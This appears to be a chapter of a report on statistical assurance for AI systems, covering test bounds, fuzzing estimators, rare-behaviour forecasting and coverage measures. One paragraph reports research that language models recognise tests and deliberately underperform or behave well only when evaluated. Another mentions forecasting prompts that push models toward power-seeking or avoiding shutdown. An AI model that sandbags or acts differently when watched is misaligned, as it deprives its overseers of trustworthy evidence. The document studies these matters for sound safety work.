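| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore replace most of the tests. One source of such evidence is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To justify 90% confidence, the company would need eight earlier assistants, all similar to this one and all shown to have met the goal.

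A prior chosen for convenience can make the result far too optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, 4,602 tests without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will also be free of failures. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates, and assume the worst case within each range. Reaching the same 99% chance now takes about 39,000 to 47,000 tests without a failure, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Most of the confidence in the first calculation came from the detailed shape of the prior, which no evidence supported.

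Failures further raise the number of tests needed. With the uniform prior, one failure doubles the total to 9,229 tests, and six failures raise it to 32,360. These totals assume that repairs leave the failure rate unchanged, an assumption Salako and Muhammad describe as more conservative than repairing the fault and starting a new count. The company's 6 failing cells came from a search, not random tests, so the totals don't apply directly, but the same caution is warranted.

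All of these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about this assumption and find that a long clean run can then reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence in the 1-in-10,000 claim rises at first and then falls as clean tests accumulate. A very long clean run suggests a reliable system, but it could also happen because every test was too easy or because a judge kept missing the same failure.

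If the system might have no faults at all, confidence approaches a ceiling instead of falling. If the assessor is 70% sure that the system is free of faults, and sees a 10% chance that test results tend to repeat each other, the ceiling is 87.5%, however many tests the system passes. Salako and Zhao consider the absence of faults plausible for simple protection systems in nuclear plants but not for driving software based on machine learning, and a language model is a poor candidate for the same reason. These results are worst cases that fit the assessor's stated doubts, not predictions, and evidence that the tests differ from each other would weaken those doubts.

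### How far a clean run should change a belief

Kaur compares how likely a clean run is from an unsafe system with how likely it is from a safer one. If a clean run is ten times as likely from the safer system, it should shift the odds tenfold in favour of safety. Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest shift that one result can produce within a given testing budget.

Suppose the unsafe system causes harm at a rate *p* and the safer one at half that rate. The likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean run from the unsafe system divided by the chance from the safer one, is

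[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table uses 520 prompts, the size of the public collection AdvBench, and an assumed starting belief of 50% on the assessor's part that the system is the unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Belief that the system is unsafe after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 49% |
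| 0.001% | 99.5% | 49.9% |

A clean run is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.001%. Even with a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the harm rate in question is below about 0.0014%. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger collections of prompts.

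The choice to give the safer system half the harm rate is arbitrary. If the safer system never caused harm, the belief in the first row would drop from 7% to 0.5%. But the belief in the last row would still be 49.9%, so the conclusion about very rare harms doesn't depend on this choice.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe assistant is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds are even before testing, a run without failures has to raise the odds that the assistant is safe a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

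Kaur finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favor the safer system, because the unsafe system would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three. The ratio therefore doesn't show that good news outweighs bad news. A single harmful answer does prove that the system can produce one, a possibility that no clean run can rule out.

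The same method works for a search if the whole campaign counts as one trial. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the search finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it reports one in an acceptable system. A clean search divides the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>). If *q*<sub>1</sub> is 90% and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, one clean search divides the odds by nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. If both chances are 90%, a clean search is equally unlikely for either system, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Interpreting a clean search therefore requires an estimate of *q*<sub>0</sub> as well as *q*<sub>1</sub>.

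The company could estimate both numbers with planted defects. Suppose the search found a failure in each of ten versions of the assistant with known defects and none in ten acceptable versions. By the zero-failure bound, it could still miss up to 26% of such defects and raise a false alarm on up to 26% of acceptable versions. With these cautious figures, a clean search of the real assistant would divide the odds by only about three. The estimate also holds only if the planted defects are as hard to find as real ones, and it may be difficult to know whether a version is acceptable.

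A system that recognises tests undermines all of these calculations. Suppose the assistant recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them. Only a tenth of the tests then show its ordinary behaviour, so a bound of 1% becomes about 10%. If it recognises every test, a clean run of any length puts no limit on its failure rate in use. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. Planted defects don't solve this, because a version that fails openly makes the search look more effective than it would be against a system that hides its failures. Replaying real customers' requests should make tests harder to recognise than elaborate attacks would, but the company would still need evidence that the assistant can't tell the replays from real use.

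## Estimating the failures a search has not found

Planted defects show how often a search misses known failures. The search's own record may also help estimate how many failures are still unknown. If the search keeps finding the same few failures, it has probably found most of those it can reach. If nearly every failure it finds is of a new kind, many more probably remain. A formula from the 1940s gives a numerical estimate based on this reasoning, but it assumes random sampling, and a search for failures doesn't sample at random.

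### Counting what turned up once

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 as a way of counting species. An ecologist who catches insects in a rain forest might want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species not yet in the collection. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is

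*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*,

where *n* is the number of insects caught so far and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species caught exactly once.

If we take one insect out of the collection, its species disappears only if the ecologist caught that species exactly once. So *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is the share of insects that would have been new if they had come last. If every insect comes from the same forest in the same way, the next one should have about the same chance of being new.

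Suppose the company replays 2,000 random customer requests and the assistant fails on 40 of them. Staff sort the failures by kind:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Quoted the old returns policy | 22 |
| Promised a refund the customer wasn't owed | 9 |
| Gave a wrong delivery date | 5 |
| Misstated a warranty | 2 |
| Accepted an expired voucher | 1 |
| Revealed another customer's address | 1 |

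Two kinds of failure appear once, so the estimate is 2/2,000, or 0.1%. About one request in 1,000 should cause a kind of failure that isn't in the table. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two kinds, and it also depends on how staff define a kind. If one warranty mistake concerned a phone and the other a laptop, and staff counted them separately, four kinds would appear once and the estimate would double.

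If the assistant had not failed at all, *f*<sub>1</sub> and the estimate would both be zero, which is too optimistic. Software testers avoid this by also counting kinds of harmless behaviour.

### Testing as species discovery

Fuzzing tests a program automatically by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. If no input has crashed the program yet, a crash would be a new species. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species, which *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* estimates.

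Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on a program that reads images. It found no crashes. The record of the first day looked like this:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
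| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

A tester who went by the last row would have thought the search was speeding up, when it had slowed down almost tenfold.

The estimate is a loose limit on the failure rate. If the inputs were independent, the zero-failure bound after 12 hours would be about 150 times lower. But that bound falls every time an input repeats harmless behaviour, whereas *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* stays high as long as the search keeps finding new behaviour.

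The same record gives an estimate of how many paths the fuzzer has yet to find. With *f*<sub>2</sub> as the number of paths taken exactly twice, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao puts the missing number at about

*f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>).

After 12 hours, this gave 447<sup>2</sup>/140, or about 1,430 missing paths beyond the 4,944 already found, so the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of the total. After 24 hours, the estimated share was 98%, which implies a total of about 5,200 paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The second estimate was too low, as expected, because Chao designed the formula to give a lower limit.

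The company could use this formula on its 4 empty cells. Suppose 6 cells received exactly one test in the search and 9 received exactly two. The formula then gives 36/18 = 2, so the search could probably still reach at least 2 of the 4 empty cells, though the formula doesn't identify which ones.

All of these estimates concern the inputs that one fuzzer can produce, in the proportions it produces them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker finds something the tester missed, provided that the attacker's resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. Customers don't produce inputs the way a fuzzer does, so an estimate of 0.1% from a search doesn't mean that 0.1% of customers will meet a new kind of failure.

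### How an adaptive search biases the estimate

A greybox fuzzer such as AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further inputs from it, much as a quality-diversity search does with its elites. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates of residual risk are systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls to an acceptable level may need a run many times longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

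This happens because each discovery makes others easier, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the search. Suppose the company's search has run 10,000 tests and 10 kinds of behaviour have appeared once, so the estimated chance of a discovery on the next test is 0.1%. That test reveals that the assistant obeys any policy a customer pastes into the chat, and the search stores the test as an elite. If the search picks this elite one time in 96, and a fifth of its altered copies lead to a new kind of behaviour, the following test has a 0.2% chance of a discovery from this elite alone. The formula gives only 11/10,001, or 0.11%, because nearly all the tests it counts came before the elite was found.

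The estimate can also be too high if testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input usually runs many pieces and a single unusual input can add hundreds of items seen once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of pieces seen once jumps to 1,021. The estimated probability of a discovery becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one piece seen only once. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

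This remedy cut the median error to a fifth on eight real programs, with a fuzzer that did not learn from its results. The estimate is still a poor measure of bugs, because most newly reached code contains none. On four programs with known bugs, the improved estimate was still about 40 to 350 times the true chance of finding one, though this at least errs on the safe side.

Lee and Böhme also measured the corrections for greybox fuzzers. The Reset method counts only what has appeared once since the fuzzer last stored a new input. The Mean Local method makes a separate estimate for each stored input, based on what its altered copies have found, and weights that estimate by how often the fuzzer picks the input.

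| Correction | Typical error on eight programs |
|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | About 70 times too high |
| Mean Local with Lee and Böhme's remedy | About 33 times too high |

Part of Reset's error may come from its formula, which, as Lee and Böhme print it, divides the recent count by the number of inputs in the whole run. Mean Local overestimates partly because it treats a stored input the fuzzer hasn't altered yet as very likely to lead somewhere new. Even with the remedy, its error ranged from a factor of about 2 on one program to almost 700 on another.

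The Mean Local estimator would suit a failure map, because the search picks each elite with a known probability. For each of the 96 elites, the company could calculate the share of its altered copies that produced a kind of behaviour seen only once, and average the shares. The estimate would probably be too high, which is better in a safety argument than too low. But the evidence for this comes from measurements on ordinary software and may not apply to a language model.

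More refined formulas for random samples don't remove the problem. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares Good-Turing with an estimator designed for lower bias and with others found by evolutionary search. All of them assume that the distribution stays the same from one sample to the next.

Forecasts of a search's progress have the same bias. Ten minutes into Böhme's run, the fuzzer AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the standard formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had found a way into a new part of the program. Most later forecasts were accurate to within a percentage point.

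*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to correct such forecasts. The method shuffles the results within recent stretches of a run so that they resemble random samples, estimates the rate of discovery from each stretch, and extends the trend. In week-long runs on five programs, the standard forecasts were usually too low. The new method reduced the error at least tenfold on four of the programs, even for some forecasts that covered a period three times as long as the run so far. It did less well in short runs because it had too little data.

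### When the map stops filling

A coverage curve can look flat while coverage is still growing, so a tester who relies on its shape instead of the formulas may stop too early. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. On an ordinary time axis, the curves always seemed to level off. On a logarithmic axis, only one program showed a plateau. For most of the others, coverage rose in a straight line, so every tenfold increase in time added roughly the same amount.

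Suppose the search had filled 80 cells of the company's map after 1,000 tests, 88 after 10,000 and 96 after 100,000. The last 10,000 tests would have added less than half a cell on average, so the curve would look flat. But if each tenfold increase in tests continued to add 8 cells, the search would fill the last 4 after about 316,000 tests, provided that requests for those cells can exist.

Liyanage and colleagues also tested seven formulas for estimating how much code a fuzzer can reach. On programs where nobody knew the true total, every formula predicted "false peaks", totals that the fuzzers later exceeded.

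Even a true plateau shows only what this search can reach. For a fuzzer, that depends on how it alters inputs, which inputs it starts from and how the test software passes them to the program. If the company's search only rewords English requests, it will eventually run out of new behaviour and *f*<sub>1</sub> will fall towards zero, even if the assistant fails on every request in Spanish. PAIR, for example, filled many cells that MAP-Elites had left empty on the same model. The company can look for such limits by changing the alteration rules or the starting requests and checking whether new cells fill.

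Another rule is to stop when the number of kinds seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. If all kinds were equally common, this would happen when the number of tests was about twice the number of kinds, and there would then be about half as many unseen kinds as kinds seen once. Real kinds of behaviour are not equally common, but some researchers have proposed that the adaptive bias is also small by then. After 24 hours, Böhme's run had 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice, so a tester following this rule would have continued, and the fuzzer did later find more paths.

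In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (February 2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues describe a plan to test the rule. They intend to check whether greybox and purely random fuzzers lead to the same estimated total at that point. They will also use artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable. The report contains no results, so the rule remains a hypothesis.

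### Rare kinds and severe kinds

The Good-Turing formula estimates how often new kinds of failure will occur, but not how severe they will be. In the sample of 2,000 requests, the estimated 0.1% for unseen kinds could consist of small slips, such as a misspelled product name, or it could include a request that makes the assistant reveal the whole customer database. The formula uses only counts, so the estimate is the same in both cases.

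The company also cannot assume that the unseen failures resemble the common ones. Developers tend to notice and fix frequent failures, and the worst entry in the company's table, the leaked address, occurred only once. To put an upper bound on the severity of unseen failures, the company would need the kind of assumption discussed earlier, such as a limit on how fast severity can change between similar requests.

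### Forecasts from the most failure-prone queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast something closer to the worst case. They choose one harmful behaviour in advance and use a small test to estimate how likely the most failure-prone query among many thousands is to cause it. The behaviour may not occur in the test at all.

Because a model's answers vary, a query that draws a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000 still has a failure probability of 0.01%. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for every query in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability expected for the most failure-prone of *n* queries. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that

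−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* · *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>

for large *n*, and they fit the constants *A* and *k* to the ten most failure-prone queries.

Suppose the most failure-prone of 100 queries fails with a probability of 0.01%, and the most failure-prone of 1,000 fails with a probability of 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. Under the formula, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the most failure-prone query is about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000.

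Small failure probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is much lower than the probability of getting any harmful answer at all.

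The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. This makes the method more conservative, but its forecasts are still too low too often to serve as upper limits.

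In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query. They counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast whether any system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead the model to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above one half.

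These experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but could not check this. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

The method can also miss a failure that is unrelated to the others. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the assistant reveal an address. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including no such request, and the ten most failure-prone requests in the test may provide no evidence that the phrase exists.

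The company can't put its 96 elites into the formula, because the search selected them for their severity. It would need a random sample of requests, with many answers to each. Jones and colleagues present forecasting as a complement to a search. A search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and it can miss others by covering the wrong inputs. A forecast depends on the trend in the sample continuing.

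### What to log

A tester who keeps only the finished archive can't make any of these estimates, because the archive holds one test per cell, no matter how many tests landed there. Treating the company's archive as the sample would give 96 cells seen once in 96 tests, and therefore a Good-Turing estimate of 100%.

The company should therefore record every test in order, including those the search discarded. Each entry needs the cell, the judge's score and the kind of behaviour, for example the sequence of tools the assistant called. Staff should define the kinds before the search starts, since merging rare kinds afterwards lowers the estimate. They must also log repeat finds before any filter removes them, because a similarity filter like the one in Rainbow Teaming would make repeats look rarer than they were.

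To correct for adaptive search, the company also has to log which elite each test came from, how the search altered that elite and how likely the search was to pick it at the time. It should also record attempts that missed their target cell, the starting requests and any change to the alteration rules. For forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, the company would keep a separate log of randomly drawn requests, with the number of answers sampled for each and how many failed.

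If storage is limited, the company can keep just a running count for each kind of behaviour and stop each count at three. This is enough for the Good-Turing and Chao formulas. Mean Local needs such counts for each elite. When a stronger test replaces an elite, the company should keep the old elite's counts, because they record what the search found while that elite was in use.

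## Structural coverage in software certification

The company's logs record its tests and the assistant's answers. With ordinary software, engineers can also record which parts of the program the tests ran. Structural coverage is the share of the program's parts that the tests ran. Aviation standards have called for it since at least 1992. Researchers have spent decades studying whether it helps find faults, so there is far more evidence about it than about failure maps.

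### Statements, decisions and conditions

Suppose the company's payment software, which is ordinary code, approves a refund if the order is less than 30 days old (*A*) and either the customer is a member (*B*) or the item is unopened (*C*). These three conditions form the rule *A* and (*B* or *C*), which programmers call a decision.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run at least once. A single test with an approved refund reaches 100% for this rule, because it runs both the check and the payment. If the programmer had written "*A* or *B* or *C*" by mistake, that test would still pass.

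Decision coverage requires each decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. The company could test a member who returns an opened item from a recent order, then the same member with an old order. The software approves the first refund and rejects the second, so decision coverage is 100%. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had forgotten *B* and *C* and checked only the date.

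Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same. For the refund rule, four tests are enough:

| Test | Recent order (*A*) | Member (*B*) | Unopened item (*C*) | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
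| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in the age of the order, and their outcomes differ, so *A* has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 2 show the same for *B*, and tests 2 and 3 for *C*.

A decision with *n* inputs has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so trying every combination of three inputs would take eight tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains this and gives figures for the software of five airborne systems. About 81% of the logical expressions had a single condition, but two had between 36 and 76 conditions. With 36 separate inputs, there are about 69 billion combinations, and MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

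### Coverage in aviation

Developers who want US approval for aircraft software usually follow the standard DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C. The coverage they need depends on how much harm a fault could do. If a fault could be catastrophic, both standards require the tests to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Decision coverage is enough for the next level down, and statement coverage is enough for the level below that.

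Engineers first write tests from the requirements, which state what the software should do. They then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code didn't run, they have to find out why. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, list four possible reasons:

- The tests are incomplete, so the engineers add tests for the requirement they had neglected.
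- The requirements are incomplete, because the code does something necessary that nobody wrote down. The engineers add the requirement and then test it.
- The code is dead, meaning that someone left it in by mistake and nothing can make it run. The engineers remove it.
- The code is deactivated, for example because it belongs to a feature that this aircraft doesn't have. The engineers show that it can't run by accident.

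Suppose a programmer at the company once added a code word that approves any refund, to make testing easier, and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions the code word, so tests written from the requirements don't use it, and the coverage report shows lines that never ran, which someone has to explain. If the testers had written tests just to raise coverage, they might have typed in the code word, seen the refund go through and reported 100% coverage.

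The official guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote gives a similar reason for starting from the requirements. Testers who work from the code tend to accept whatever it does as correct, and they can't discover that a programmer never implemented a requirement.

Full coverage can't reveal code that was never written. If refunds to gift cards need a second approval and the programmer forgot to write that check, there is no line for coverage to report as untested. A test written from the requirement would fail. Measuring coverage while running such tests can also reveal code that no requirement explains. If the second approval is missing from both the requirements and the code, neither method will find the omission.

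Code can also be wrong even when tests cover all of it. Hayhurst and Veerhusen show that the four tests in the table would all pass if the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written (*A* and *B*) or *C*. The tests even achieve MC/DC on this incorrect rule, which would refund an unopened item from three years ago. If test 4 had used an old order for an unopened item from a non-member, the set would still have achieved MC/DC on the correct rule and would have caught the mistake. In their analysis, tests that achieved MC/DC usually caught a single wrong operator or variable, but there was no clear pattern in whether they caught misplaced brackets.

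In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. But when Dupuy and Leveson studied the software of one satellite in 2000, they found that the tests added to reach MC/DC exposed important errors, and that MC/DC cost little more than weaker forms of coverage.

### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, point out that a set of tests is hardest to judge when every test passes, because the tests may be too weak or the software may be mostly correct. The company has this problem with its 90 quiet cells. Coverage is attractive because engineers can measure it even when nothing fails, but it is useful only if tests with higher coverage also tend to find more faults.

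In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. They assembled 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They then planted thousands of small faults in each program and counted how many each suite detected.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of all sizes, coverage correlated strongly with fault finding, at 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means that both rank the suites in the same order and 0 means no relation. But a larger suite usually has higher coverage and finds more faults because it contains more tests. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations were generally low to moderate. The correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero for a library that handles dates and times, and from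 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for one that handles Microsoft documents.

Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can point to neglected code, but high coverage doesn't show that a test suite is effective. They also suggest that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without improving quality. Their evidence for this is weaker, because their suites rarely came close to full coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage helps only near that level. They reply that such a benefit is irrelevant to most developers, who never reach that level, but developers of the most critical aircraft software are required to reach it.

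Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which criticises the practice of fixing the number of tests. The paper argues that developers write tests to exercise the program, and the number of tests results from that rather than from a target such as 30. Size and coverage therefore rise together, and fixing one removes much of the variation in the other. If the two were perfectly correlated, suites of equal size would all have the same coverage, leaving no differences in coverage to compare.

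They also describe a statistical problem in studies that look at one real fault at a time. Each suite either detects the fault or doesn't, and the correlation between coverage and a yes-or-no result can't reach 1 when coverage follows a bell curve. If 90% of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is 0.58, so even a perfect relationship looks moderate. This objection applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many planted faults that each suite detected.

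Chen, Gopinath and colleagues ran their own comparison on 231 real faults in Java programs. They built suites by choosing tests at random and keeping only those that covered something new. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. However, when they cut a complete suite down to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often no longer detected the fault. Coverage was useful for choosing which test to add next, but it was a poor basis for discarding the other tests or deciding when to stop.

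### Tests written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this kind of study with tests written by language models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, they collected 101,123 tests from 11 models, most released in 2025, for 318 pieces of Java code, each with a faulty and a repaired version. A suite detected the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

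When the models wrote tests after reading the repaired code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage, which is close to decision coverage, tended to detect a larger share of faults. The correlation across models was 0.861, and it stayed almost as high when Zhao and colleagues limited every suite to five or ten tests. Within a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. A developer could therefore use coverage to choose between models but not to pick the better of two sets of suites from the same model. The result across models rests on only 13 data points, and two of the models account for two points each because they ran in two modes. It may also partly reflect general ability, if stronger models write tests that both run more code and check it more carefully.

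When the models read the faulty code instead, the correlation was weak across models as well as within each model. In one example, a function should have treated two copies of the text "abc" as equal even if the program stored them in different formats, but the faulty version treated them as different. A model that had read this version wrote a test that passed only if the function treated them as different. The test ran the faulty line and passed, so it raised coverage without detecting the fault.

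The company could make the same mistake if it asked a language model to write tests from the assistant's past conversations. If the assistant had been quoting the old returns policy, the tests might include that policy as the expected answer. The company can avoid this by taking the expected answers from its written policies, as aircraft engineers take theirs from the requirements.

### When coverage becomes a target

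Developers who must reach a coverage figure can change the code instead of improving the tests. A programmer could split the company's refund rule into two lines, one that checks whether the customer is a member or the item is unopened, and a second that combines that result with the age of the order. The software behaves the same, but the lines now count as separate decisions under MC/DC.

Four easier tests are then enough: an old order from a member with an opened item, an old order from a non-member with an unopened item, a recent order from a non-member with an opened item, and a recent order from a member with an unopened item. The tests for old orders count towards coverage of the line that checks membership and unopened items, even though the software rejects old orders whatever the result of that check. If the requirement was that the customer must be a member *and* the item must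 be unopened, but the programmer wrote "or" by mistake, all four tests would still pass. With the rule on a single line, MC/DC would require a test of a recent order that meets only one of these two conditions, and that test would fail.

This example comes from *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2016). Gay, Rajan and colleagues wrote each of four real avionics systems in two versions, one with at most one logical operator per decision and one with longer decisions. They then generated tests to achieve MC/DC on each version. The versions with longer decisions needed between 2.25 and about 16.7 times as many tests as the simpler ones.

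When Gay and colleagues ran the tests from the simple versions on the versions with longer decisions, coverage dropped to between 13% and 68%. Those tests also found 18% to 99% fewer planted faults than tests generated for the longer decisions. Developers therefore have a financial reason to write code in a way that weakens the tests. Programmers may also split long decisions for good reasons, such as readability, so Gay and colleagues recommend leaving the code as it is and measuring coverage on an equivalent version with the longer decisions.

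The same thing can happen on a failure map. Merging neighbouring cells raised the company's visited coverage from 96% to 100% without any new tests. A team with a coverage target could choose the coarser grid because it is easier to read, without intending to deceive anyone.

### Neuron coverage

Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network because the program runs nearly the same lines of code for every input. The network's behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as part of a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron is a small unit of the network that produces a number for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

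Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. One divides the range of values each neuron produced during training into many sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts values outside that range. The early studies reported that adding inputs designed to fool the network raised coverage, and the researchers took this as evidence that the measures could detect errors.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the extra coverage could have come entirely from having more tests. In their experiment, 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.5% of the sections in an image classifier. Adding 5,000 images designed to fool the classifier raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

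They then compared test sets of equal size on nine combinations of network and data. Measures based on which neurons the tests covered had no general positive correlation with the share of inputs that caused errors. A measure of how unusual the network's internal response was, compared with its responses to the training data, had at least a moderate correlation with errors in more than half of the combinations.

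Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to older language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They made small alterations to texts and separated the altered texts that caused a mistake from those that didn't. Adding the texts that caused mistakes to a test set increased coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than adding the same number of harmless ones. Coverage reflected variety more reliably. In 26 of 33 comparisons, a varied set of texts had higher coverage than sets made of many small alterations of a few texts.

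The threshold also had a large effect on coverage. On Llama-2, the same original texts covered 97% of the neurons with a threshold of 0.25, 60% with 0.5 and 37% with 0.75. On BERT, the original texts alone covered 100% at the lowest threshold, so adding altered texts couldn't raise coverage.

One later measure avoids thresholds by calculating how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this measure. If two tests make a neuron produce 10 and −10, the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests that produce 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's designers had tried to prevent such drops by ignoring any test that lowers coverage, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the larger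 values come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do. In experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.4%.

Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure needs three properties: new tests can't lower it, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and it has a known maximum. Visited coverage on a fixed grid has all three, although impossible cells may keep it below 100%. But the number of candidate cells for cleared coverage can fall, because a new test may find a failure in a cell where earlier tests found none. The company should welcome that drop, since the earlier number was too optimistic. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating coverage as a measure of the ability to find faults. A few tests of unusual inputs may expose many faults while covering very little.

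### What a failure map could borrow

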